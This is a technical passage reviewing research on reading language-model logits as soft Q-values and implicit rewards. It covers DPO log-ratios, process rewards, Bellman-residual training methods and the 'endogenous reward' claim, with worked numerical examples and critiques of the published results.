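The tuned model still generates aa more often than ba, so ranking them by log-probability gives the wrong order. Log-ratios rank them correctly because dividing by the reference probability removes the reference model's bias toward a. Each sequence's total log-ratio is its original reward minus 1.053, the soft value of the prompt.

The scale of the reward can also be inferred from people's choices, but not from a model's output alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more often people disagree about two responses, the closer their rewards must be. If everyone prefers the same response, no finite reward difference fits best, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows.

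### The token-level derivation

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss in the token MDP. They solve the KL-penalized soft Bellman equation for r, add up the rewards along a response, and replace Q(s,a) − V(s) with β log π(a|s). The intermediate soft values cancel, which leaves

Σ r(s,a) = V(s_0) + Σ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

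V(s_0) drops out of the comparison between two responses, just as Z(x) did.

The derivation relies on the one-to-one match between rewards and optimal Q-functions, which Rafailov and colleagues prove for the undiscounted case in their appendix. If two different rewards had the same optimal Q-function, we could work backward from the ends of the texts to the first token where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so V(s') is the same for both. The two Q-values at this token must therefore differ, which contradicts the assumption.

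Rafailov and colleagues state the result under "mild assumptions". The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the value at the end of each text is zero, and that a text never returns to an earlier state. Working backward from the end of a text also requires a maximum length, which a real model's context limit provides. The proof omits the β log π_ref term of the Bellman equation, but this does not affect the result because the term is the same for both rewards as long as the reference model has full support.

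For a single token, the equations give

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

so the log-ratio is the true reward plus potential-based shaping. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any reward in this way, including dense rewards, which arrive throughout a text instead of only at the end. The log-ratio version leads to the same optimal policy and the same choice probabilities, provided that the responses being compared start from the same prompt and run to the end.

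This also means that people's choices between complete responses can't show which tokens earned the reward. In the table, starting with b has a log-ratio of 0.381 even though the original reward for that token was zero. The log-ratio measures how much a token improves the outlook for the rest of the text, and starting with b makes ba possible.

This algebra holds without preference training, even for untrained networks, as does the statement that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The DPO loss connects the log-ratio to human judgment, and the training data determine how closely the log-ratio matches the true reward. For a good match, people's choices have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons have to cover the responses that matter, and training has to find a solution that generalizes to new responses.

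### Evidence from 2024

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia 2.8B, an open model that they tuned with DPO to summarize Reddit posts.

In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, and colored each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and job title stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. In two more examples in the appendix, a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong in the summaries also stood out. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. A word that contradicts the post is also improbable under an ordinary language model, and the figures don't show whether the same tokens would have stood out using the reference model's log-probabilities alone.

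They next tested search. Some methods search for high-reward text by scoring partial responses with a separately trained value function. By the same cancellation as before, maximizing the tuned model's log-probability over the next few tokens is equivalent to maximizing the reward plus β log π_ref over those tokens, plus the soft value of the state they reach. So if DPO has found the optimal policy, searching for text with high probability under the tuned model also searches for high reward.

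Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely ones. They generated summaries for 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 to compare them with the summaries people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers see this as over-optimization of an imperfect reward. The gain at five beams fits their theory, but they tested only DPO models, so it's unclear how much beam search would have helped the reference model.

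They also offer an explanation for a puzzle in DPO training, where the probability of the preferred responses often goes down. If we average the log-ratio over responses from the reference model, we get

E_ref[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference model imitates those responses well, any later change to the model must lower their average log-probability. In the experiments, the log-ratios of preferred responses fell when fine-tuning came first and stayed above zero without it.

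This explanation is correct about averages, but it doesn't depend on interpreting the model as a Q-function, because the identity holds for any change to any model, whatever the purpose of the training.

### Accuracy on new responses

A log-ratio and a conventional reward model with a flexible enough network can both represent any reward, but they may learn different rewards from the same comparisons. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Its explicit reward models were language models with an added linear layer that outputs a score, and its implicit reward models were the log-ratios of DPO-trained models.

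Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets, and measured how often each model gave the preferred response a higher reward. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on held-out data from the training dataset, and in over 90% on five other datasets. They report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average across the settings with unfamiliar data, and by 7% at most.

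The difference also affected further training. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels new responses, and the language model then trains on those labels. One experiment started with a version of Gemma-2B that had been through one round of DPO and trained it for two more. With labels from an explicit reward model, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09% to 13.86%. With labels from its own log-ratio, it rose to only 11.13%.

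Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts the proposed explanation that language models make poor implicit reward models because they must learn to do both. A log-ratio can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For example, if δ equals β, a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response would stay below three in a billion.

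They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, an implicit model based on Pythia-1B picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model, but the implicit model never generated a valid route.

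Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how the implicit model handles individual tokens. Suppose that every training response is a single token and that the network's internal representations stay fixed. The difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected tokens is the difference between their logits, so the loss changes the output weights for only those two tokens. Any two tokens that never appeared in training then have equal log-ratios for every prompt, and the implicit model ranks them no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model scores the internal representation of the response, so it can rank new tokens correctly if the network represents similar meanings in similar ways.

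With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance on paraphrases, because raising the probability of one word takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were about 2% accurate.

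The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data, and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
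| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. Those trained on chat did about 10 points better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. That result is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that implicit models did consistently worse on unfamiliar data. However, the datasets Lin and colleagues used covered chat, instructions and summaries, and moving between these may be closer to a change of wording than to a change of subject.

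Two other differences between the models don't account for the gap. It remained when Razin and colleagues let the explicit model use the representations of every token in the response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

### Credit for individual tokens

The log-ratio could judge whole responses accurately and still reward the wrong tokens. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, found cases where it rewarded the wrong tokens. In a grade-school math problem, it gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not to decisive numbers such as "$7" and "$133". These examples were selected, as were the Reddit summaries, and they suggest the opposite conclusion.

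Chen and colleagues' alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), uses a separate network to score each token given the preceding text. In theory, these scores are the logits of a softmax policy and would match the optimal Q-values up to a constant in each state. But computing the softmax for every token would require scoring the whole vocabulary, so they assume that the best policy is almost deterministic and replace the normalizing terms with a fixed margin. The resulting loss compares the average token scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Adding a constant to all the scores in one state would now change the loss, so the link to Q-values is only approximate.

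They used each reward model, based on Llama-3-70B, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The scores are the percentages of problems that the trained model solved on the first try:

| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 66.26 | 27.22 | 67.55 | 29.60 |
| Log-ratio from DPO | 68.67 | 27.39 | 68.54 | 26.55 |
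| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 72.10 | 34.45 |

Tuning the small model directly with DPO gave 68.16 on GSM8K and 29.80 on MATH. A log-ratio from a much larger model therefore added little on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score.

Q-RM was nevertheless the least accurate of the three at choosing the better of two complete responses. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it scored 82.21%, compared with 84.67% for the log-ratio and 87.21% for the model that gives one score per response. Comparing complete responses mainly tests their total scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how a reward model divides each total among the tokens. Q-RM's advantage could also come from how Chen and colleagues used the scores, since they treated each token's score as the full return from that token onward.

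### Process rewards from outcome labels

A more favorable result for log-ratios comes from mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Training a process model usually requires expensive labels for every step. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train an outcome model whose reward is a log-ratio, then use the log-ratio of each step as that step's process reward.

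They justify this with an identity. Suppose that a response is complete up to token t and the reference model writes the rest. If r(y) is the total log-ratio of the finished response y, then

β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)] = Σ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

where the sum covers only the tokens up to t. The identity holds because the tuned model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1.

In the two-step example, the reference model chooses a or b equally often after an opening b, and the final log-ratio is either 0.947 or −1.053. The average of these two values is −0.053 and the maximum is 0.947. The identity gives 0.381, the log-ratio of the opening b in the table. Yuan and colleagues prove that the partial sum always lies between the average and the maximum and that, with fixed rewards, it approaches the average for large β and the maximum for small β.

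The partial sum of the log-ratios between two models' token probabilities has been called an exact Q-value, and *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies the same idea to machine translation. The sum is exact when the reward is the model's own log-ratio, and this holds for any two models with full support. Whether it also estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer depends on how well the outcome training worked.

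Yuan and colleagues point out that the identity doesn't depend on the training loss, so they could also use a cross-entropy loss, which treats σ(r) as the probability that a single response is correct. This loss doesn't need pairs, but the soft value of the prompt no longer cancels. The average log-ratio over new responses from the reference model can't be above zero, even for a prompt that the reference model always answers correctly. The log-ratio can still rank responses to one prompt, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how likely each is to be correct.

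Their main test needed only such rankings. They trained a reward model on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled by whether the final answer was right. Three other models then wrote 64 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose the one whose worst step had the highest reward. This outperformed their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling many ways to finish the solution and checking the answers. Collecting those labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model. Adding the step labels to the log-ratio model did not improve it further.

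When the reward model started from a model that had already had preference training, leaving out the reference model and choosing solutions by the tuned model's log-probabilities alone also made little or no difference to accuracy. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact form of the reward in the identity.

Choosing a good solution is also easier than finding the faulty step in a bad one. ProcessBench tests error-finding by asking for the earliest error in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 31.3% for EurusPRM, which uses implicit process rewards, and 28.9% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels, so log-ratios did slightly better than those labels here too. The paper's own method, which guesses step labels from the final outcome and corrects for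 noise, scored 53.0%.

Chen and colleagues tested implicit process rewards in reinforcement learning. With PPO, the trained model solved 66.12% of GSM8K and 27.87% of MATH, almost the same as with one score per response. With REINFORCE, it solved 65.58% and 27.81%, which was worse than with one score per response. These results and the ProcessBench scores come from developers of competing methods.

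PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) keeps training the reward model during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns process rewards from labels for their final outcomes. Each update combines the rewards for individual tokens with the outcome reward, using the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline. Lin and colleagues found that a fixed log-ratio became less accurate as the responses changed, and training on current responses should reduce this problem.

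*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps, and notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The paper trains its reward model on pairs of runs with a DPO-style loss, using a recent copy of the agent as the reference. However, the result of an agent's action can depend on chance. The log-ratio then reflects the expected value of the next state, while the run continues from the state that actually occurred. The soft values no longer cancel exactly, so a run's total log-ratio can differ from its total reward by more than a constant.

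## When logits estimate the value of an external reward

A model's logits always satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the reward that we get by running the equation in reverse. If the reward comes from outside the model, for instance from a program that checks math answers, the logits may fail to satisfy it. Researchers call the error for a single token the Bellman residual:

Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − V(s')

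Suppose that an untrained model has logits of zero for both tokens in every state of the two-step example. Its soft value is then log 2, or 0.693, wherever it still has a token to choose. With α = 1 and the original rewards, its residuals are:

| Text | Reward | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | −0.693 | −1 | −1.693 |
| ab | 1 | −0.693 | −1 | −1.693 |
| ba | 2 | −0.693 | −2 | −2.693 |
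| bb | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the residual is zero for every action in every state, the policy and its soft values are optimal for that reward.

A policy can be optimal even if its logits fail this test, because adding a constant to all the logits in a state changes the residuals but not the policy. To test the policy alone, we can compute the total reward minus α log π for each complete text. If the policy is optimal, this number is the same for every text with the same prompt. In the example, it is 2.6265 for all four texts under the optimal policy, but ranges from 1.386 for bb to 3.386 for ba under the untrained model.

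### Scoring whole sequences

An energy-based model scores each complete response, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Sampling from such a model is difficult because each probability depends on the scores of all possible responses. A next-token model only has to normalize over the possible next tokens at each step.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two kinds of model correspond one to one. If a sequence's score is the sum of token scores r(s,a), then exactly one set of logits satisfies

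q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

and the next-token model with these logits gives every response the same probability as the energy-based model. This is the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1, but Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability.

The logits have to include V(s') because a next-token model chooses the first token before the second, so the first token's logit has to reflect every text that could follow. In the two-step example, the exponentials of the four scores add up to 13.83, and the two texts beginning with a contribute 5.44 of that. The probability of opening with a must therefore be 0.393, and the soft Q-value of a is log 5.44, or 1.693.

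Blondel and colleagues also prove that fitting either kind of model to the same data leads to the same minimum loss, provided that the models can represent any function. For imperfect logits q, they bound the difference between the energy-based distribution p and the next-token model π:

KL(p ‖ π) ≤ 2T × max |q*(s,a) − q(s,a)|

Here T is the maximum length and q* is the exact solution. If T is 1,000 and the largest error is 0.01, the bound is 20, which allows the two distributions to be very different. The largest error is taken over every possible context, including ones that almost never occur. It also includes harmless errors, since adding 5 to all the logits in one state loosens the bound without changing the model's probabilities.

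Blondel and colleagues trained tiny Transformers with vocabularies and sequence lengths small enough to compute every probability exactly. The next-token model could use only earlier tokens, while the energy-based model could use the whole sequence. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. Applying the formula to the energy-based model's token scores also reproduced the next-token model's logits. These results confirm the algebra when both networks can fit the data, but they don't show how closely a large language model approaches the minimum.

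### Does next-token training look ahead?

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is shortsighted and produces models that fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues counter that the model with the lowest possible loss accounts for the future through V, so planning failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. The ICML 2026 lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

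Suppose a writer chooses "an" because the next word will be "apple". To match the writer, a next-token model must give "an" the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with it, so its choice of article reflects the words likely to follow. Next-token training doesn't prevent a model from learning such patterns.

Even a word-frequency model, which ignores context, can be described as acting "as if" it had planned, because it matches an energy-based model that scores a text by adding up the log-frequencies of its words. Whether the logits contain any future value depends on how we divide a sequence's score among its tokens, and they contain none if the reward for each token is log π.

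The proof therefore describes the probabilities a perfect model would output, not how a network computes them. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the network's task is difficult, because it must account for all possible futures using only the past. They do not compare how hard the two kinds of function are to learn, leaving that for future work.

### Path consistency

To train logits on an external reward, we could reduce the squared residual of each token. But when the only reward comes at the end, the targets for earlier tokens depend entirely on the model's own estimates of V, which are poor at first. Nachum and colleagues instead add up the equations along a sequence of actions. The intermediate soft values cancel, and without discounting this leaves

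V(s_1) − V(s_t) = Σ [r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

where the sum runs over the actions between the two states. They call this property path consistency. Under the optimal policy it holds for every sequence of actions, including bad ones such as bb. Ordinary Q-learning has no such identity, because the rewards after a poor action don't add up to the value of the best one.

A learner can therefore train on text from any source, such as people, older models or its own earlier attempts. This is called off-policy training. Path consistency learning minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, using either separate networks for the policy and the values or a single network whose Q-values supply both.

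Guo and colleagues adapted the single-network version to text. They combined a loss for each token with a loss for the sequence from that token to the end, which connects early tokens directly to the final reward. The gradient of their loss passes through log π, which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the chosen token.

The soft values came from a slowly updated copy of the network and were held fixed. Since log π doesn't change when all the logits in a state rise by the same amount, this loss never directly trains their overall level. That level determines V, so V can improve only as a side effect of other changes to the network's weights.

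### Where the soft values come from

Later methods handle the level of the logits in different ways. In *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a second network to estimate V and set Q(s,a) to β log π(a|s) + V(s). The language model then determines the differences between a state's Q-values, with their level set by the second network.

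One method trained on stored solutions to math problems, giving more weight to solutions that the current model was more likely to write. With a Gemma model, it solved 64.5% of GSM8K, compared with 63.5% for DPO and 39.7% before training. It worked best when the training targets used everything up to the end of the solution. When the targets relied slightly more on intermediate values, accuracy fell to 60.2%, which suggests that those values were not very accurate.

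In one published example, a solution mistakenly sets two unequal numbers of baseball cards equal. The estimated value falls from 0.67 to 0.10 at the mistake and then to 0.001. It later rises to 0.47, although the solution is still wrong.

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, avoid the second network by building each Q-value from log-ratios:

Q_t = Q_0 + Σ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

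The sum covers the tokens up to t. Before training, they estimate Q_0 for each prompt by sampling 800 responses from the reference model and counting the successes. (This Q omits the β log π_ref term that we added to the reward earlier.)

These Q-values provably satisfy the Bellman equation at every token before the last, whatever the network's weights, so those tokens can't be used to test the model. The only possible error is a difference between the final Q-value and the actual reward. If that difference were zero for every possible response and Q_0 were exact, the policy would be optimal.

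### A single residual for each response

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the logits themselves as Q-values, without a second network or an estimate of Q_0. Their method, TBRM, adds up the residuals of all the tokens in a response and then squares the total. The loss is the average, over sampled responses, of

[logit(s_1,a_1) − r/β − log π_ref(response) + Σ log π(a_h|s_h)]²

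where r is the reward for the whole response and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Dividing the reward by β lets the logits work at temperature 1. If β = 1 and we leave out the reference model, the expression in brackets for the untrained model in the two-step example is the last column of the table of residuals.

Only the first state's logits need the right level. If we add 3 to both logits in the state that follows a first token of a, the first token's residual falls by 3 and the second's rises by 3, so the loss doesn't change. TBRM can therefore find the optimal policy without learning correct absolute Q-values for later tokens.

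Yuan and colleagues prove that the model's shortfall from the best achievable reward, after the KL penalty, is at most 2β times its average total residual. The average is over responses from either the model or the optimal policy, whichever average is larger. For the untrained model in the example, this bound is 4.31, while the true shortfall is 0.240. Adding 1.924 to both first-token logits doesn't change the model's behavior but lowers the bound to 0.46.

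We can't sample from the optimal policy, so a further theorem uses the loss on the training data to bound how far the trained model falls short of that policy. It assumes that the network can represent the optimal Q-function and that the data cover the responses the candidate models would write. The bound gets looser as responses get longer or coverage gets worse.

The experiments used β = 0.002. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of answering correctly by exp(500). That policy would almost always solve a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. The trained models fell far short of this on new problems, so we can infer little from the theoretical optimum about what their logits had learned.

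### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Another option is to compare several responses to one prompt so that the level cancels. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, takes each response's total residual and subtracts the average total residual of the other responses. All the responses share a starting state, so V(s_1) cancels. These differences get between 80% and 99% of the weight in the loss, and the original TBRM loss gets the rest.

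Li tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds rose from 74% to 84%, but first-attempt success rose only from 55% to 56%. Relabeling failures raised first-attempt success to 64%. If the model reached the wrong number, Li changed the prompt to ask for that number, which made the attempt a correct solution. The evidence is limited to this one game.

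*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different loss. Its method, GN-IVO, samples a group of responses and cuts them all off at the same random step. For each partial response, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the previous one. It then normalizes these ratios to sum to one across the group, and trains the model to match them to the values of exp(reward/β) for the finished responses, normalized the same way.

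Choi and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this loss recovers the soft value of every partial response up to a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. In practice, they normalize the reward weights within each group for stability. This normalization changes the target for unfinished responses, so the proof doesn't apply exactly.

The reference model also changes after every iteration. If each update were exact, ten updates would have the same effect as one update with a tenth of the KL penalty. The method penalizes departures from the original model less as training continues.

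### Results against policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of responses that score better than expected. PPO usually estimates the expected score with a second network, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The table compares policy-gradient methods with methods that train logits as values. The TBRM rows show the average of the published accuracies on six math benchmarks.

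| Method | Model | Test | Score (%) | Policy-gradient score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Policy Optimization | Llama-3.1-8B | Programming contests, first attempt | 6.3 | 8.4 (PPO) |
| TBRM, one response per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six math benchmarks | 42.9 | 41.9 (PPO) |
| TBRM, four responses per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six math benchmarks | 45.4 | 44.1 (GRPO) |
| GN-IVO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 60.0 (GRPO) |
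| GN-IVO | Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 17.3 | 18.8 (GRPO) |

Most of the differences are small. GN-IVO's lead on AMC 2023 is 2.5 points, or one problem. GN-IVO did better on open-ended tasks scored by reward models. With a small Llama model, its average score for helpful answers was 3.37, compared with 2.01 for GRPO.

The savings in computation are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. It ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses per prompt, but was about 1.3 points less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

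Cohen and colleagues' Soft Policy Optimization did worse than PPO on the first attempt at a problem but better when both had ten attempts. PPO quickly settled on one solution per problem, so extra attempts helped it less and less, while Soft Policy Optimization kept its solutions varied. In Soft Policy Optimization's best run, half the training data came from stored correct solutions, including some by people and a larger model. A version without stored data also beat PPO over ten attempts, so the stored data don't explain the whole advantage.

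Accuracy on finished problems doesn't show whether the logits estimate values well for unfinished ones. Cohen and colleagues came closer to testing this in a shorter experiment. They found tokens where the chance of success changed sharply, estimated that chance by having the reference model complete the solution ten times, and trained the Q-values at those tokens toward the estimates. This improved performance significantly, while adding the same completions with only their final rewards made no difference. Training on final rewards had apparently left some of those intermediate values inaccurate, even though they satisfied the Bellman equation exactly.

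## The claim that pretrained models contain a reward model

The methods in the previous section trained logits on rewards from outside the model, such as checks on math answers. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, and that a simple formula extracts it from the logits without further training. If so, developers could stop collecting human preferences to train separate reward models.

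### From next-token training to a reward

The derivation follows the same steps that reduced IQ-Learn without a penalty to maximum likelihood. It ends with one expression to maximize over the demonstrated tokens:

Σ [Q(s,a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s,a')/α)]

Each bracket equals α log π(a|s), where π is the softmax of Q. Next-token training maximizes the same sum with logits in place of Q-values. Li and colleagues conclude that a trained model's logits solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem in which the writers of the training text are the experts. Treating the logits as Q-values and applying the inverse soft Bellman operator gives what they call the endogenous reward:

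r̂(s,a) = logit(a) − V(s') = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

The equivalence is correct, but without a penalty this inverse reinforcement learning problem is the same as next-token training, so solving it reveals nothing more about the writers. The trained logits are also only one of many solutions, because all the logits in a state can be shifted by any constant without changing the next-token probabilities.

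The proof also doesn't cover generalization beyond the training text. Most long passages occur only once in a collection, so a model that maximized the likelihood would give a probability close to 1 to whichever token came next. The objective doesn't constrain the model's predictions for passages outside the collection. Real networks' probabilities are useful because the networks stop well short of that maximum and generalize to new text.

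### Ranking by likelihood

When we add up the endogenous reward over a complete response, the soft values between the first state and the last cancel:

Σ r̂(s,a) = α log π(response|prompt) + V(prompt)

The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so ranking those responses by total endogenous reward gives the same order as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

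A model's most likely response can be wrong even when the model usually answers correctly. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. It phrases the Canberra answer in ten equally likely ways but the Sydney answer in only one. Each Canberra response has a log-probability of −2.81, while the Sydney response has −0.92 and so gets the higher reward. A policy that maximized this reward would always answer Sydney, and its accuracy would fall from 60% to zero.

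Developers already use generative verifiers, which show a language model a question and a response, ask whether the response is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues present this as a special case of the endogenous reward. If we treat the verdict as a one-token response, its total reward is α log P(Yes) plus the soft value of the prompt. But that prompt includes the response being evaluated, so its soft value differs between responses and doesn't cancel when we compare them. To compare responses by the probability of "Yes" alone, we have to leave the soft value out of the reward.

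The two scores can also conflict. A model might be likely to write the Sydney response but give "Yes" a low probability when asked whether that response is correct.

### The theorem about preferences

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the quality of the endogenous reward. Both assume that the training text was written by a single expert who is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward r*. Both measure the model's error by ε, the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities over all tokens and contexts.

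The first theorem concerns choices between two responses. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the endogenous reward and the true reward each give a probability that they will prefer the first response. The theorem says that these two probabilities differ by at most

αHε/2

where H is the length of the responses. The proof is short. For a soft-optimal expert, the difference between two responses' true rewards is α times the difference between their log-probabilities under the expert. The endogenous reward gives the same formula with the model's log-probabilities. Each response can contribute an error of up to αHε, and the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is never more than 1/4.

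For responses of 1,000 tokens, with α = 1 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so that bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.0002 in every context the model could encounter, including text unlike anything in its training data.

Every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward, so assuming this of the expert adds no further restriction. The stronger assumption is that people judge responses by the same reward that explains how often the expert writes them. If so, r* itself ranks responses by how likely the expert is to write them.

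Suppose the expert answers a hard question with "I don't know" once in a thousand times, a log-probability of −6.9. The rest of the time it writes careful answers of about 300 tokens, which are common as a group only because there are so many of them. If each token of one such answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a log-probability of −208. With α = 1, the true reward must then be 201 higher for "I don't know" than for that careful answer, so people should prefer "I don't know" practically every time.

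### The theorem about reinforcement learning

The second theorem bounds how much true reward two policies lose relative to the expert, when the reward for each token lies between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, the bound is H²ε for the model after next-token training and Hε for the policy that maximizes the total endogenous reward. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, which they say reinforcement learning eliminates.

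The second policy maximizes reward without entropy, so it always writes the response that is most likely under the original model. In the two-step example, suppose the model has copied the expert perfectly, so both have an average reward of 1.46. The second policy always writes ba and gets a reward of 2. With perfect copying there are no errors to compound, so the whole gain comes from dropping the entropy term. On the objective the expert was supposed to be maximizing, which is reward plus entropy, the expert scores 2.63 and the second policy still scores 2.

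A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better policy, either. Suppose the model copies the expert except after an opening b, where it swaps the probabilities of the two second tokens. The most likely text is now bb, so the policy that maximizes the endogenous reward always writes bb and earns zero. Sampling from the flawed model earns 0.54 on average, because it sometimes writes one of the other texts. Maximizing likelihood can therefore magnify a model's mistake, which is consistent with the theorem because it allows for a large loss when ε is large.

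The quadratic bound for the original model can also be tightened. If ε is small, the KL divergence between the expert and the model over a whole response is at most about Hε². A standard inequality then limits the loss in reward to roughly H^1.5 × ε, which grows more slowly than H².

### Why stop after one round?

If training on the endogenous reward improves a model, we might extract a new reward from the improved model and train again. Li and colleagues say another round would change nothing, because the improved policy is already optimal for both the first reward and the new one.

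By the same argument, the first round of reinforcement learning would have no effect if it used an entropy term at the same temperature, because the original model is soft-optimal for its own endogenous reward. The first round changes the model only because it removes or weakens that term.

In practice, developers usually keep a KL penalty toward the starting model, and a second round can then change the policy further. In the two-step example, a penalty with β = 1 raises the probability of ba from 0.534 to 0.776. If we extract the reward again and use the new model as the reference, a second round raises the probability to 0.964. The policy stops changing after one round only if that round removed all its randomness.

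### How the experiments compute the reward

The experiments in *Generalist Reward Models* use a weighted sum of token rewards instead of the plain sum. Earlier tokens count more because, according to an appendix, they influence later ones. The weight on the token at position t is γ^(t−1), but never less than a fixed minimum. On the main benchmark, γ is 0.93 and the minimum is 0.03. In the other experiments with weighted sums, γ is 0.95 and there is no minimum. The appendix gives no reason for the different settings.

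With γ = 0.95, the first 14 tokens carry about half the total weight. The 300th token has less than a millionth of the first token's weight, so in a solution of that length, getting the final answer right has almost no direct effect on the reward.

The weights also stop the soft values from canceling. At temperature 1, without a minimum weight, the total becomes

Σ γ^(t−1) log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_1) − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−2) V(s_t)

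where the second sum starts at t = 2. The soft values of unfinished responses now affect the ranking. They depend on the level of the logits in each state, which next-token training leaves arbitrary.

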